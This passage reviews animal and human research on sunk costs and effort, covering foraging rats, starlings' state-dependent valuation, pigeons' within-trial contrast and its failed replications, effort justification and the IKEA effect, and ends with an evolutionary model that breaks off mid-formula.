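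Wikenheiser and Redish then estimated how strongly the rats resisted skipping a feeder. The rats were more reluctant in sessions when time was more valuable. The energy they had spent running there can't fully explain this, because the running was the same in every session. Wikenheiser and Redish concluded that the rats tracked an investment that included both energy and the value of their time. *Subjective costs drive overly patient foraging strategies in rats* (Wikenheiser, Stephens and Redish, 2013), a fuller account, describes the results more cautiously, as consistent with a harmful influence of past considerations.

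But the feeders were equally far apart, so a rat that skipped one had to run as far to the next as it had just run. Its reluctance to skip a feeder could come from either the run it had just made or the one it would have to make next. The theorem's basic example has the same ambiguity, and only varying the two runs separately would resolve it.

People can also overstay when they know it is a bad idea. In *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils*, researchers told participants beforehand that trying to find every reward in a patch would hurt their performance. Some people overstayed anyway, while the gerbils did not. The participants' answers afterward and their training results did not suggest that they had misunderstood the task.

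### Past costs as information

Past costs can still affect a forward-looking animal when it has to learn about its surroundings. To apply the theorem, a forager needs to know the average rate at which it can get food. Zalabak et al. (2026) describe the best policy as leaving when the expected next reward falls below a threshold set by the average rate experienced so far. A costly journey lowers that average, so a forager that is still learning how long journeys usually are has a reason to stay longer in the next patch.

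A forager that is slow to learn that journeys have become shorter can stay too long in each patch. Suppose a forager moves from an area where journeys take 40 minutes to one where they take 10, with the same patches as before. It starts with an estimated earning rate of 1.11 units a minute, and after each visit and journey it moves that estimate halfway toward the rate it has just achieved. It will stay 20 minutes in the first patch, 14.5 in the second and 12.1 in the third, approaching the best stay of 10. Past journeys affect these stays only by changing what the forager expects to earn later.

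People face a similar learning problem in an apple-picking game that Sara Constantino and Nathaniel Daw developed. As *PET-measured human dopamine synthesis capacity and receptor availability predict trading rewards* describes it, players choose between picking again from a tree that yields less each time and traveling to a new one. Travel takes 6 or 12 seconds, and trees run out quickly or slowly. Each combination lasts only six and a half minutes, so expectations from one could easily carry over into the next.

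But slow learning should also make a forager leave too early at first when its journeys change from short to long. Unless animals start with low expectations, slow learning should not make them stay too long in general. It is also unlikely to explain the behavior of Kane and colleagues' rats, which had five days of training in each condition before the five days of testing, with the order of conditions balanced across rats. Nonacs mentions another difficulty for this explanation. In a 1993 experiment by Kamil and colleagues, blue jays stayed too long in empty patches, and feeding them beforehand made them stay even longer. Nonacs takes this as a sign that the jays were not underestimating their environment.

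A forager that is unsure what kinds of patches there are, or which kind it will find next, also has reason to put less weight on the rewards it predicts beyond the current patch. Kane and colleagues point to theoretical work in which such discounting arises because distant outcomes are harder to predict. The forager should then overstay less as it learns about the patches. In one study in Nonacs's review, parasitoid wasps, which lay their eggs in other insects, spent too much time in poor patches at first but less as they gained experience. *Sex differences in patch-leaving foraging decisions in rats* suggests that animals may also stay partly to learn about their surroundings, along with other reasons such as avoiding predators.

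When predators may be hiding in a patch, the time a forager has already spent there can be a good reason to stay. In simulations by Nonacs, predators hid in some patches, so a forager that had survived for a while in one could infer that it was probably safe. The risk of being killed was 10 percent in the first time step and less than 2 percent by the tenth. Moving to another patch carried a 5 percent risk of death on the way and then the 10 percent risk again on arrival. When survival was all that mattered, foragers that followed the marginal value theorem achieved only 21 percent of the fitness of those that also took account of danger and their own energy reserves, which stayed longer. Foragers that followed the theorem came within 2 percent of the best result when the risk was the same everywhere and did not fall with time.

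In the wild, an animal may become less willing to leave a patch the longer it has been there, even with the same amount of food left, because each minute without a predator attacking is further evidence that the patch is safe. Laboratory animals face no predators, so this explains why they stay too long only if they bring habits from more dangerous surroundings into the experiment.

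## Starlings, locusts and fish that prefer what they met in need

The starlings in the travel experiments stayed longer at a feeder right after a long journey. Past effort can also affect a much later choice between two options that an animal learned about under different conditions. In *Cost can increase preference in starlings* (2002), Kacelnik and Marsh had starlings fly one meter 16 times to reach a key of one color, and 4 times to reach a key of another color. Pecking either key gave the same food. When the birds later chose between the two keys without having to fly first, most preferred the color that had followed 16 flights.

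The birds had no unfinished task to quit at that point, so although Kacelnik and Marsh relate the result to the sunk-cost and Concorde fallacies, it concerns preference rather than persistence. It also doesn't show that the birds like hard work. Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro point out in *Testing cognitive models of decision-making* (2022) that animals in such experiments choose to get without work what they usually had to work harder for.

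### The same food is worth more to a hungry animal

Kacelnik and his colleagues explain the preference by state-dependent valuation, in which an animal remembers an option as better because it met that option when in greater need. Food usually does more for a hungry animal than for a well-fed one. If the animal stores the benefit it felt at the time as the option's value, it will later favor whatever it met when hungry.

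Suppose that reserves of r units are worth √r to an animal, so that each further unit adds less than the one before. A meal that lifts a hungry animal from 2 to 3 adds

√3 − √2 = 0.318,

while the same meal lifting a well-fed animal from 7 to 8 adds

√8 − √7 = 0.183.

An animal that stores these gains will value the source it met when hungry 74 percent more than the other, although both provide the same meal. It will prefer that source however hungry it is when it chooses. A forward-looking animal would have no preference, because it would gain 0.318 from either source with reserves of 2 and 0.183 from either with reserves of 7. If the animal that stores gains had met both sources equally often at each reserve level, it would store an average of about 0.25 for each and would have no preference either.

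Effort can have the same effect by using up energy. Suppose a starling has reserves of 5, each flight uses 0.05, and the value of its reserves is their square root. After 4 flights it has 4.8 left, and a meal of one unit adds 0.217 in value. After 16 flights it has 4.2 left, and the same meal adds 0.231, or 6 percent more. But the whole trip, including the meal, adds only 0.044 in value with 16 flights, compared with 0.172 with 4. A bird that valued whole trips would therefore prefer the color that followed 4 flights. Kacelnik and Marsh found the opposite preference, which this account can explain only if the bird values each color by what it gained after the flying was over.

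The example also raises a doubt about the explanation, because a few short flights use little of a bird's reserves and so should change the value of food only slightly. A slight difference in value can still produce a strong preference if the animal nearly always takes the higher-valued option, provided it can tell the two values apart.

### Varying hunger directly

Experimenters can avoid this difficulty by changing how hungry the animal is instead of how hard it works. In *Energetic state during learning affects foraging choices in starlings*, Marsh, Schuck-Paim and Kacelnik trained 12 wild-caught birds on two colored keys in separate sessions. Each bird was hungry when it used one key and had eaten before it used the other. The rewards were identical, and the birds earned food equally often from both keys before choosing between them, so they could not prefer one simply because it had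 produced food more often. They significantly preferred the key they had used when hungrier.

Kacelnik and colleagues' review describes a 2005 experiment in which Pompilio and Kacelnik measured how much longer starlings would wait for food from a key they had met when hungry. That key delivered food 10, 12.5, 15 or 17.5 seconds after a peck, depending on the treatment, while the key they had met after eating always took 10 seconds. When the delays were equal, the birds strongly preferred the key from their hungry sessions. The preference weakened as that key's delay grew, and disappeared at 17.5 seconds. The pattern was the same whether the birds were hungry or fed when they chose.

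The point of indifference gives a rough measure of the effect. If a starling values food in proportion to its benefit divided by the delay, it will be indifferent between a key with a 17.5-second delay and one with a 10-second delay only if its stored benefit for the slower key is 75 percent larger. The closeness to the 74 percent in the square-root example is a coincidence, because that example's reserve levels are arbitrary. If birds mind each extra second less than this formula assumes, a smaller difference in stored benefit would be enough to explain their indifference.

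According to *Locust research could tell us why Elvis preferred peanut butter sandwiches* (2006), a University of Oxford press release, starlings can prefer a 15-second wait to a 10-second one even when their behavior shows that they know both delays precisely. The preference therefore doesn't seem to come from a distorted memory of the wait.

### When the alternatives were worse

Besides hunger and effort, the alternatives available when an animal learns about an option can change its later preference. In another experiment that Kacelnik and colleagues review, Pompilio and Kacelnik put starlings in two settings. One had a key that gave food after 5 seconds and a key that gave it after 10. The other had a different 10-second key and a 20-second key. When the starlings later chose between the two 10-second keys, they preferred the one that had been the better option in its setting.

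The actual delay still mattered. The birds preferred the 5-second key to the 10-second key when each had been the better option in its setting. In another version, the second setting had delays of 14 and 28 seconds. The birds then had no preference between the 14-second key, the better option there, and the 10-second key, the worse option in the first setting. They could tell these delays apart, because they preferred the 10-second key when they met both in the same setting.

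A 1992 experiment by Belke found a similar preference in pigeons, but the birds had chosen between the two options in each setting during training, so they may have learned a habit of pecking the better one. Grace and Savastano later trained pigeons in a similar way but measured separately how much the birds responded to an option and how much they would work to reach it. The birds responded more to the option that had been the better one, but showed no preference when they could choose which option to reach. Pompilio and Kacelnik's starlings met one key at a time during training, so they could not have learned a habit of choosing one key over another. Their preference is therefore better evidence that the keys had acquired different values.

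Kacelnik and colleagues propose that an animal assigns a value to each option when it meets it and ranks those values later. They use these results to argue against the view, influential in research on people, that a preference exists only once someone has to choose. Their proposal fits the finding that hunger during learning matters more than hunger at the time of choice. Present hunger can still affect the value of food, but if it doubles the value of both options, their order stays the same.

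### Peppermint, lemon and two states of hunger

In 2006 Pompilio, Kacelnik and Behmer reported a similar preference in locusts. Locusts that met peppermint-scented grass when hungry and lemon-scented grass when less hungry later preferred the peppermint grass. Swapping the odors reversed the preference, so a natural liking for peppermint cannot explain it.

A locust could acquire the preference in two ways. Hunger might change its senses so that the same grass tastes better or stronger, or the locust might sense the grass in the same way but store a higher value for it because eating it did more good. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* notes that the insects preferred the odor from their hungry sessions however hungry they were when tested. The preference must therefore come from something they had stored earlier, since their senses during the test cannot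 explain it.

It is still unclear what hunger changed during learning. Hunger may have made the locust's mouthparts respond more strongly, so that it learned to associate peppermint with better-tasting grass. The locust would then have remembered accurately what it tasted, but hunger would have biased the taste itself. We can't tell from the choices alone whether this happened or whether hunger changed the value the locust stored. An experimenter would need to record how the taste organs respond to the same grass when the locust is hungry and when it is fed, then test whether the preference remains when those responses are equal.

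The starlings provide somewhat better evidence, because a bird can show that it knows how long each key takes. That rules out only a mistake about the delay, since a starling could know that both keys take 10 seconds and still remember the food from one as tastier.

Banded tetras, which are freshwater fish, show the same preference. In 2009 Aw and colleagues trained them with one option when they were deprived of food and another when they were close to fully fed, then tested them in both states. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* replots the results, which show that the fish chose the option from their deprived state more often than chance in both tests. The paper compares this with measurements of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from reward, whose response to a signal for food was also stronger when the animal had experienced the signal in a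 depleted state. A learning model in which the value of a reward depends on the animal's current need reproduces the fish's choices.

Fish, birds and insects are only distantly related, so the agreement between them suggests that the effect is widespread. But most of these experiments come from Kacelnik's group and its collaborators, and they share a basic design in which the animal meets each option in only one state. In the wild, an animal will often meet the same food both when it is hungry and when it is fed, and the stored values should then differ much less. Kacelnik and colleagues expect the mechanism to be useful in natural conditions, where the benefit of food tends to rise with hunger and scarcity.

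### Twenty pecks and one peck

The psychologist Thomas Zentall and his colleagues have a different explanation, which doesn't require the animal to be short of energy. They propose that a reward seems better when it follows a worse event in the same trial, an effect they call within-trial contrast. *"Work ethic" in pigeons* (Clement, Feltus and colleagues, 2000) introduced the idea in a study of eight pigeons.

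Each trial began with a white circle on the center key. In half the trials, the circle disappeared after one peck, and two colors appeared on the side keys. In the other half, it took 20 pecks, and two different colors appeared. One color in each pair led to food 6 seconds after a single peck, and the other led to nothing. The two rewarded colors therefore required the same further effort and wait, and led to the same food. Once the birds were choosing correctly 90 percent of the time with both pairs, they had another 20 training sessions.

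When the pigeons could choose between the two rewarded colors, they chose the one that had followed 20 pecks in training 69 percent of the time, significantly more than chance. This preference did not differ significantly whether the test began with 20 pecks, one peck or none, which suggests that the birds had not merely learned to choose one color after 20 pecks and the other after one. They also pecked the two colors at about the same rate during training, so Clement and colleagues doubted that the harder task had made the birds more excited or more inclined to peck whatever followed.

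In the contrast explanation, a color becomes more attractive when it comes with a larger improvement in mood. Suppose that food brings a pigeon's mood to 10, whatever it was before. If one peck puts the bird at −1 and 20 pecks put it at −5, food improves its mood by 11 units after one peck and by 15 after 20. In state-dependent valuation, the preference arises because the same amount of food is worth more when reserves are low. Both explanations predict that an animal will prefer food it met when hungry, since a hungry animal is worse off before it eats. They make different predictions about events that are unpleasant but use little energy.

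The pigeons also chose between the two colors that had never led to food, and picked the one from the 20-peck trials 84 percent of the time. This result is harder to interpret. Clement and colleagues suggest that some of a rewarded color's value transfers to the color shown beside it. But if only some of the value transfers, the preference between the unrewarded colors should be weaker than the preference between the rewarded ones, and it was stronger, though not significantly so. An earlier version of the experiment, which presented only one color at a time during training, found no consistent preference.

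### The replication record

Other researchers have had difficulty repeating the result. Vasconcelos, Urcuioli and Lionello-DeNolf set out to test one explanation of it but could not produce the preference. They tried several versions of the procedure, but none of the five experiments they reported in 2007 replicated the original finding. They suggested that Clement and colleagues' result might have been a false positive.

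Zentall and Singer replied that other experiments supported the effect and that the pigeons in the failed replications may have had too little training after they learned the task. In *When Is a Failure to Replicate Not a Type II Error?* (2007), Vasconcelos, Urcuioli and Lionello-DeNolf answered that repeated attempts had failed to reproduce the original effect, and that needing so much additional training would suggest the effect was unreliable. Members of the group later gave pigeons at least 60 additional sessions in two experiments, one using the original procedure and the other a procedure similar to the starling one. The pigeons showed no significant preference in either experiment for the colors that followed more work.

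Arantes and Grace also failed to replicate the effect in 2008. Their pigeons tended to choose the color from the training trials whose opening was least like the opening of the test, whereas the opening made no significant difference in the original study. Their result suggests that choices in this kind of test may reflect more than the value of the colors. Zentall's group replied that some of these pigeons had previously worked on schedules with little food, which may have made 20 pecks seem less unpleasant. The group also responded to the failed replications of 2007, saying that the effect often takes 35 to 65 training sessions to appear.

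The training explanation fits poorly with the original experiment, in which the pigeons needed only about two sessions to learn the task and then had 20 more. It fits even worse with the later failure after at least 60 additional sessions. Prior experience is a more plausible explanation, and experimenters could test it by randomly assigning pigeons to work on lean or generous schedules beforehand.

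In the original experiment, the average bird chose the 20-peck color 19 percentage points more often than chance, and the reported test implies a standard deviation of about 13 points between birds. If the true effect were that large, another experiment with eight pigeons should detect it more than nine times in ten, so several failures in a row would be very surprising. The most likely explanation for the failures is that the first experiment overestimated the effect, that the effect depends on conditions nobody has identified, or both. It would be premature to conclude that contrast never occurs, since Zentall reports preferences in pigeons after more pecking, after longer delays and after trials without food.

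### Waiting compared with flying

Aw, Vasconcelos and Kacelnik compared the two explanations in starlings in 2011. In two experiments, the birds waited for different lengths of time before a key became available, and in a third they made different numbers of flights. They later chose between the keys without having to wait or fly. The birds preferred keys that had required more flying, but had no preference between keys that had required different waits.

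State-dependent valuation predicts this pattern if flying uses much more energy than waiting. Within-trial contrast predicts a preference after any sufficiently unpleasant event, which could include waiting, since starlings ordinarily dislike waiting for food. The flight experiment had three keys with different requirements, so it could also test whether the birds' preferences were consistent. They were strongly transitive, meaning that if the birds preferred A to B and B to C, their preference for A over C was at least as strong as each of the other two. We would expect this if each key had a stored value that depended on the work that came before it.

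The result favors state-dependent valuation but is not conclusive, because the waits may have been less unpleasant to the birds than the flights. In that case, a contrast account could also predict a preference in only one of the experiments. A better comparison would use a wait and a number of flights that the birds dislike equally. The experimenter could find these by letting the birds choose which to go through for the same food, and adjusting the wait until they had no preference. If the birds then came to prefer a key that followed the flights over one that followed the wait, unpleasantness alone could not explain the preference.

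Pigeons also provide some indirect evidence. Kacelnik and colleagues count them among the animals that prefer options they met when hungrier, but pigeons don't reliably prefer options that followed more pecking. State-dependent valuation can account for both findings if 20 pecks barely affect a pigeon's reserves and several hours without food affect them a lot. Contrast could also account for them if hunger is far more unpleasant than pecking. Measuring the energy used in each task would help distinguish the two explanations, because state-dependent valuation should produce a larger preference where the difference in energy is larger.

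### Why a higher value need not mean persistence

*Macphail (1987) Revisited*, a review of pigeon cognition, distinguishes the bias of preferring rewards that took more work from the bias of persisting because of past investment. Kacelnik and colleagues are less strict and describe the higher value of items that were harder to obtain as equivalent to sunk-cost observations in people. The distinction matters because state-dependent valuation can make an animal give up a task as easily as continue it.

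Suppose a starling has waited 8 of the 10 seconds for food from a key it has always used when well fed. A second key now becomes available, which has a 3-second delay and which the bird has always used when hungry. Staying takes 2 more seconds, while switching takes 3 and gives the same food. Dividing the stored benefits from the square-root example by the time remaining gives 0.183/2 = 0.091 for staying and 0.318/3 = 0.106 for switching. The bird therefore abandons the 8 seconds it has invested and waits longer for the same food, because it learned the second key's value when hungry.

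State-dependent valuation depends on the conditions in which the animal learned about each option, so it affects choices even when the animal has done no work just before choosing. It could produce a sunk-cost effect if working toward a reward raised the reward's value enough to keep the animal working during the same attempt. To test this, an experimenter would have to train animals on every option when they are equally hungry and have done the same amount of work, then randomly vary how much work they do before they can quit.

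## Effort and liking in people and rodents

People also tend to value an outcome more highly because they had to work or suffer for it, an effect psychologists call effort justification. The name reflects a theory about how people make sense of their own behavior, and it is hard to see how that could apply to a locust. Comparing people with rodents can help show whether the theory is needed to explain the effect.

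### A severe initiation

People who go through a harsh initiation to join a club may think highly of the club simply because they were keen to begin with. In *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959), Aronson and Mills removed this self-selection by randomly assigning 63 college women to three groups of 21. Each woman believed she was joining a series of discussions about the psychology of sex. Women in the severe group first had to read 12 obscene words and two explicit passages aloud to the experimenter, supposedly to show they were not too embarrassed to take part. The mild group read five tamer words, and the control group read nothing.

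All the women then listened over headphones to a recorded discussion of sexual behavior in animals, which they thought was live. Aronson and Mills had made it as dull as possible, with speakers who mumbled and contradicted themselves. The women rated the discussion and the speakers on 17 scales from 0 to 15. The average total was 195 in the severe group, 171 in the mild group and 167 in the control group. The severe group's ratings were about one and a half points higher per scale than those of the other two groups, and both differences were significant.

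Aronson and Mills explained their result using Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, in which people feel discomfort when two of their beliefs conflict. A woman who has embarrassed herself to join a group, and then finds the group boring, can ease the discomfort by deciding either that the initiation wasn't so bad or that the group is more interesting than it seemed. A harsher initiation is harder to play down, so she is more likely to change her opinion of the group.

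The severe reading may have affected the ratings in other ways, however. Passing it was more of an achievement, and the women may have been so relieved afterward that anything would have seemed pleasant. To test such alternatives, Gerard and Mathewson, in *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group* (1966), used electric shocks instead of reading, and only some of the women believed that the shocks were an initiation. Stronger shocks increased liking for a dull discussion among those women but not among the others, which counts against relief alone as the explanation.

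Kamau (2013), in *What does being initiated severely into a group do?*, repeated the original experiment with 70 people and paid about half of them a reward for completing the initiation. A reward gives people another reason for going through with it, so it should reduce dissonance. The effect of severity did depend on the reward, which suggests that a harsh initiation does not always have the same effect. The original finding has held up in some form, but all three experiments were small.

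### Boxes, paper cranes and Lego

The women in these experiments suffered to get something that other people had made, whereas Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011), in *The IKEA effect*, studied people who made the thing themselves. They gave 52 students either a plain IKEA storage box to assemble or the same box already assembled, then asked how much they would pay for it. Students whose bid was at least as high as a randomly drawn price bought the box at that price, so they had no reason to bid more or less than the box was worth to them. Students who had assembled the box bid 78 cents on average, and the others bid 48 cents.

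In a second experiment, people folded origami frogs and cranes. They bid 23 cents for their own work, while other people bid 5 cents for it. The other people bid 27 cents for origami by experienced folders, only slightly more than the beginners bid for their own. Another 14 students folded cranes and guessed what the average student would bid for them. Their guesses averaged 21 cents, close to their own bids of 19 cents, so they seem to have believed that others would share their opinion.

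Norton and colleagues then tested whether the work had to leave a finished product. Pairs of students received different Lego sets of 10 to 12 pieces. Some pairs received the sets already built, some built them, and some built them and took them apart again. Each student then bid on both sets.

| Condition | Average bid for own set | Average bid for partner's set |
|---|---|---|
| Already built | $0.32 | $0.26 |
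| Built by the student | $0.84 | $0.42 |
| Built and taken apart | $0.43 | $0.29 |

Only the students who had built their sets and left them intact bid significantly more for their own. Those who took their sets apart had done more work and handled the pieces for longer, so neither effort nor contact is enough to explain the higher bids.

In the last experiment, 39 students assembled an IKEA box, but some had to stop before the final two steps. Those students bid an average of 59 cents, compared with $1.46 among students who finished. They may have bid less partly because their boxes still needed work, although the remaining steps were easy. Every student did some building, so the experiment can't show whether the unfinished work added any value.

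If work makes people like a product more only once it is complete, this liking cannot explain why they keep going with half-finished projects. That agrees with Arkes and Blumer's doubt that people come to enjoy a floundering investment. People may still continue because they expect to love the result, but then they are responding to a future benefit rather than to the sunk cost.

The evidence for the effect is weaker than its popularity suggests. The difference between builders and non-builders appeared with boxes, origami and Lego, but several of the key results only just reached significance. Even if the true effect in the first experiment were as large as estimated, another experiment of the same size would find a significant difference only slightly more than half the time. The same three researchers later studied the cause in *Bolstering and Restoring Feelings of Competence via the IKEA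 Effect*, focusing on the feeling of competence people get from making something. Replications by researchers with no stake in the idea would be stronger support than these repeated findings from the same team.

### Sugar water after fifty presses

Because rats can't rate a reward on a scale, researchers gauge how much they like sugar water by the length of their licking bursts. *Rational Accounts of Animal Behaviour?* (Dwyer and Burgess, 2011) explains that rats make more licks per burst when the water is sweeter and fewer when it contains more quinine, which is bitter. Burst length can be a better measure of liking than the amount an animal drinks. In *Memory-dependent effects on palatability in mice* (Austen, Strickland and Sanderson, 2016), mice licked in longer bursts as the sugar water got sweeter, but the total amount they drank rose and then fell.

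Lydall, Gilmour and Dwyer (2010), in *Rats place greater value on rewards produced by high effort*, followed up an accidental observation from a pilot experiment, in which rats licked in longer bursts as the number of lever presses they needed for sugar water increased. In the main experiment, rats licked in longer bursts when the sugar water had taken 50 presses than when it had taken 10.

Fifty presses also take longer than ten, so Lydall and colleagues gave other rats sugar water at the same times without requiring any presses. These rats, too, licked in longer bursts after longer intervals, but the difference was smaller. Waiting therefore seems to explain part of the effect and pressing the rest.

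It is not clear what pressing does. According to Dwyer and Burgess, the work may put the rat in an unpleasant state that makes the sugar seem better by contrast. They also consider an explanation based only on taste. Drinking sugar water makes the taste receptors less responsive for a while, so a longer gap lets them recover. This could explain the effect of waiting, but it would explain the effect of pressing only if pressing sped up the recovery, which nobody has shown.

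Johnson and Gallagher's experiments with mice, published in print in 2011, are harder to explain with tired taste receptors. Their mice worked harder for one food than for another and later preferred the food they had worked harder for, outside the place where they had earned it. Signals that had accompanied this food also became more rewarding. In a second experiment, described in Live Science's *Taste Test*, the mice could earn a high-calorie and a low-calorie liquid. They drank more of the low-calorie liquid if they had worked hard for it, and licked it more in the first minute, which suggests that it tasted better to them. Johnson and Gallagher speculated that this helps animals accept poor food when food is hard to find.

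The change in taste may be modest. *Assessing reward preference using operant behavior in male and female mice* (2023) notes that effort increases the palatability of less-preferred rewards more than that of preferred ones, but that there was no known case of effort reversing a preference.

### Avoiding effort and valuing it

Rats, mice and people generally choose the easier of two ways to the same reward. In a 2018 review, Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola used the term "effort paradox" to describe how people and animals avoid effort, yet value things more because of the effort they took.

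The two tendencies are compatible because a person can want to avoid work beforehand and still value the result more after doing it. Suppose a student would pay 48 cents for an assembled box and 78 cents for one she had built, as in the averages above, and would pay 40 cents to avoid the building. Building adds only 30 cents of value, so she should prefer the assembled box at the same price. Once she has built the box, the effort is sunk, but she still values the box 30 cents more than an assembled one.

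Effort can also be valuable in itself. *The Role of Subjective Expectations for Exhaustion and Recovery* gives the example of people who enjoy the effort of playing chess without being paid. A player who loses may still think the afternoon well spent. This differs from valuing what the effort produces, since a student may dislike building an IKEA box and still prize the box.

People and animals may also learn to like effort because it has been rewarded before. The psychologist Robert Eisenberger called this learned industriousness. If a reward repeatedly follows hard work, the feeling of working hard becomes a secondary reinforcer, something rewarding because of what has followed it before. *The pleasure of effort* (2025) describes early experiments in which rats and children worked harder and persisted longer on a task after being rewarded for a hard task than after being rewarded for an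 easy one.

These early results may have another explanation, because rewarding a hard task also rewards success at it. More recent experiments therefore rewarded effort directly. Participants did memory tasks of varying difficulty while researchers measured how hard their hearts and blood vessels were working. The researchers based rewards on these measurements instead of on scores. According to *The pleasure of effort*, people rewarded this way become more willing to take on effortful tasks, even when the effort brings no immediate benefit.

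The three kinds of value lead to different choices. A mouse that has come to like a food because it was hard to get should want that food even when it is free. Someone who enjoys effort should choose the harder of two puzzles even if both earn the same prize. If the enjoyment is learned, it should depend on whether effort has been rewarded before, and it should carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

Liking the product or the work raises the expected payoff from continuing, so even a person with no sunk-cost bias will continue for longer. These findings therefore don't show a sunk-cost effect by themselves. A test for the bias must also hold constant how much people will enjoy the remaining work and its result.

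### Mental effort already spent

Until recently, most experiments on mental effort and sunk costs asked people to choose between finished options. In 2009 Cunha and Caldieraro had people choose a product in an imagined shopping task, then told them about a slightly better one. People who had put more mental effort into the first choice were more likely to keep it. In 2010 Ross Otto tried to replicate this three times and failed. Cunha and Caldieraro defended the effect in a reply, but the question remained open.

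In *Throwing good effort after bad*, Bogdanov, Devine, Otto and colleagues suspected that the kind of decision mattered. People in the shopping task get a product either way, but people who stop a project get nothing for the work they have done, so past effort might weigh more heavily when they decide whether to continue.

They tested this in 36 students in a laboratory and then in 89 people online. In each round, participants saw a "project" with a 40, 50 or 60 percent chance of success and decided whether to solve an arithmetic problem for it. Participants believed they might receive $1 if the project succeeded. The problems, such as adding and subtracting four numbers within a few seconds, came in two difficulty levels, both fairly demanding. Participants knew that solving the problem correctly didn't affect the chance of success.

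A third of the projects ended after one problem. In the rest, participants learned after solving the first problem that the project needed a second. They saw its difficulty and a new chance of success, then decided whether to go on. Bogdanov and colleagues compared these decisions with the first decisions in one-problem projects, which participants made before doing any work. In both experiments, participants were much more willing to solve a problem if they had already solved one for the same project. Willingness was higher in 84 percent of laboratory participants and 92 percent of online participants.

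The published coefficients for the online experiment imply the following probabilities that a typical participant will take on the next problem when the chance of success is 50 percent.

| Work already done | Next problem is easier | Next problem is harder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 48% |
| One easier problem | 96% | 86% |
| One harder problem | 93% | 93% |

Bogdanov and colleagues interpret both the rise from the first row to the others and the rise from 86 to 93 percent in the last column as sunk-cost effects. They found a difference between having solved an easier problem and having solved a harder one only when the next problem was harder, not overall. The laboratory experiment showed the same pattern.

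The large rise from the first row has a forward-looking explanation. When participants accept a new project, they don't know whether it will need one problem or two. Two thirds of projects need a second, so someone who always continues will solve 1.67 problems per project on average. When participants decide whether to continue, only one problem remains, for the same possible reward. Even someone who disregarded the effort already spent should therefore be more willing to continue than to start.

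Selection could also explain some of this rise. Participants reach the second decision only if they accepted the first problem. They will turn down more projects at the start when they are tired or bored, so the second decisions will come disproportionately from moments when they were willing to work. This closely resembles the attrition bias on the Restaurant Row task. Bogdanov and colleagues' analysis accounts for some people being more willing than others in general, but not for one person's willingness changing from round to round.

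Selection may also explain the smaller difference in the last column. Participants who accepted a harder first problem have shown that they don't mind harder problems, at least at that moment, so the difficulty of the second should matter less to them. In the table, it matters only after an easier first problem. A sunk-cost effect should also have made people more willing to continue with an easier second problem after a harder first one, but the implied figure is slightly lower, at 93 percent instead of 96. Nearly everyone accepted these problems, which could hide a small increase but wouldn't produce a decrease.

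Another limitation Bogdanov and colleagues discuss is that participants who have just solved a harder problem may feel more confident about solving another. They also say that time is hard to separate from effort, because participants who took longer over the harder problems showed a larger effect. On average, though, harder problems took only 70 milliseconds longer in the laboratory and 2 milliseconds longer online.

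The experiments show that people who have begun a project are likely to continue it, and the close agreement between the results suggests that this behavior is reliable. The evidence that past mental effort is the reason is much weaker. An experiment could remove both the self-selection and the difference in future work by giving some participants a first problem without asking whether they want to do it, and telling everyone that exactly one more is needed.

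### Explanations that fit other species

Dissonance requires an animal to notice a conflict between what it did and what it got. Lawrence and Festinger proposed in 1962 that rats do this, but Dwyer and Burgess object that simpler processes can explain the rats' licking. They appeal to Morgan's Canon, a rule from the 1890s against explaining an animal's behavior by a higher mental process when a lower one is enough. Evidence from ants strengthens the case for a simpler process, because few people would suppose that an ant needs to justify its choices. In *Greater effort increases perceived value in an invertebrate* (2018), Czaczkes, Brandstetter and colleagues tested whether ants prefer a cue associated with food that took more effort and whether they lay more of the chemical trail that guides others to the food. They concluded that effort made the food seem more valuable.

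Contrast can apply to ants, rodents and people, since it requires only that work is unpleasant. It fits an experiment in which adults preferred a long wait to a shorter period of pressing hard on a device, but later preferred the signal that had followed the pressing. In *Animals Prefer Reinforcement that Follows Greater Effort*, Zentall reports similar preferences in adults, children and pigeons. The main reason for doubt is that researchers have repeatedly failed to replicate the pigeon result. State-dependent valuation could also explain such preferences when the work uses enough energy, but it would not explain why people overvalue a paper crane.

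Ownership explains much less. A rat drinks the sugar water at once whether it has pressed the lever 10 times or 50, so it doesn't own one reward more than the other. In the Lego experiment, students who received a pre-built set bid only 6 cents more for their own than for their partner's, not a significant difference. Competence better explains why taking a set apart removed most of the effect, since the students no longer had anything to show for their skill. But it is hard to apply to a mouse that licks a liquid faster, and even harder to apply to an ant.

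Learned industriousness applies to both rats and people, but it predicts only that an animal will be more willing to work after work has paid off. Lydall and colleagues found that the reward itself became more attractive. Another kind of learned association may be involved in people's food preferences. In *Rewarding behavior with a sweet food strengthens its valuation* (2021), children who had to work for a food valued it more than children who received it unconditionally. The children may have liked it more because of the work, or they may have inferred that adults use only good things as rewards.

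A simpler explanation for rats does not rule out dissonance in people, because similar behavior can have different causes. Gerard and Mathewson's experiment is the best reason to still consider dissonance. Contrast predicts that a discussion will seem better after a stronger shock, whatever the listener thinks the shock was for. The women liked the discussion more after a stronger shock only when they believed they had endured it to join the group, so their liking seems to have depended on what they thought the shock was for.

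## Evolutionary models of valuing the past

A starling may prefer a feeder because it was hungry when it first used it, even if another feeder supplies food faster. Such a habit can survive natural selection because selection acts on how well a rule does on average, across all the situations in which animals use it. Suppose an animal following a rule gains 2 units of energy in nine situations out of ten and loses 10 units in the tenth. The average gain is 0.8 units, so the rule can spread. An experimenter who recreates only the tenth situation will see the animal making a serious mistake. Biologists and psychologists call a rule ecologically rational if it does well in the environments where it evolved, even if it fails elsewhere.

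Such a claim depends on which other rules could have evolved, because a rule that gains 0.8 units will still disappear if a rival rule gains 1.

### Weighting food by need

The biologists John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston proposed in 2012 that state-dependent valuation is ecologically rational. *Is state-dependent valuation more adaptive than simpler rules?* (Halpern and Seeman, 2016) describes the biologists' model and compares it with simpler rules. In the model, an animal must survive a winter of 500 time steps. It can store up to 10 units of energy, uses one unit per step, and starves if it runs out. Conditions are either good or sparse, and the animal cannot see which. They have a 2 percent chance of changing at each step, so each spell lasts 50 steps on average.

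Food A gives an average of 1.8 units per step in good conditions and 0.8 in sparse ones, while food B gives 1.4 and 1.2. The animal can choose between the two in half of the steps and finds only one of them in the rest.

The animal remembers a single number for each food. Whenever it eats, it moves that food's number 2 percent of the way toward the benefit it felt from the meal, which is

w = u·e^(k(r − 5)),

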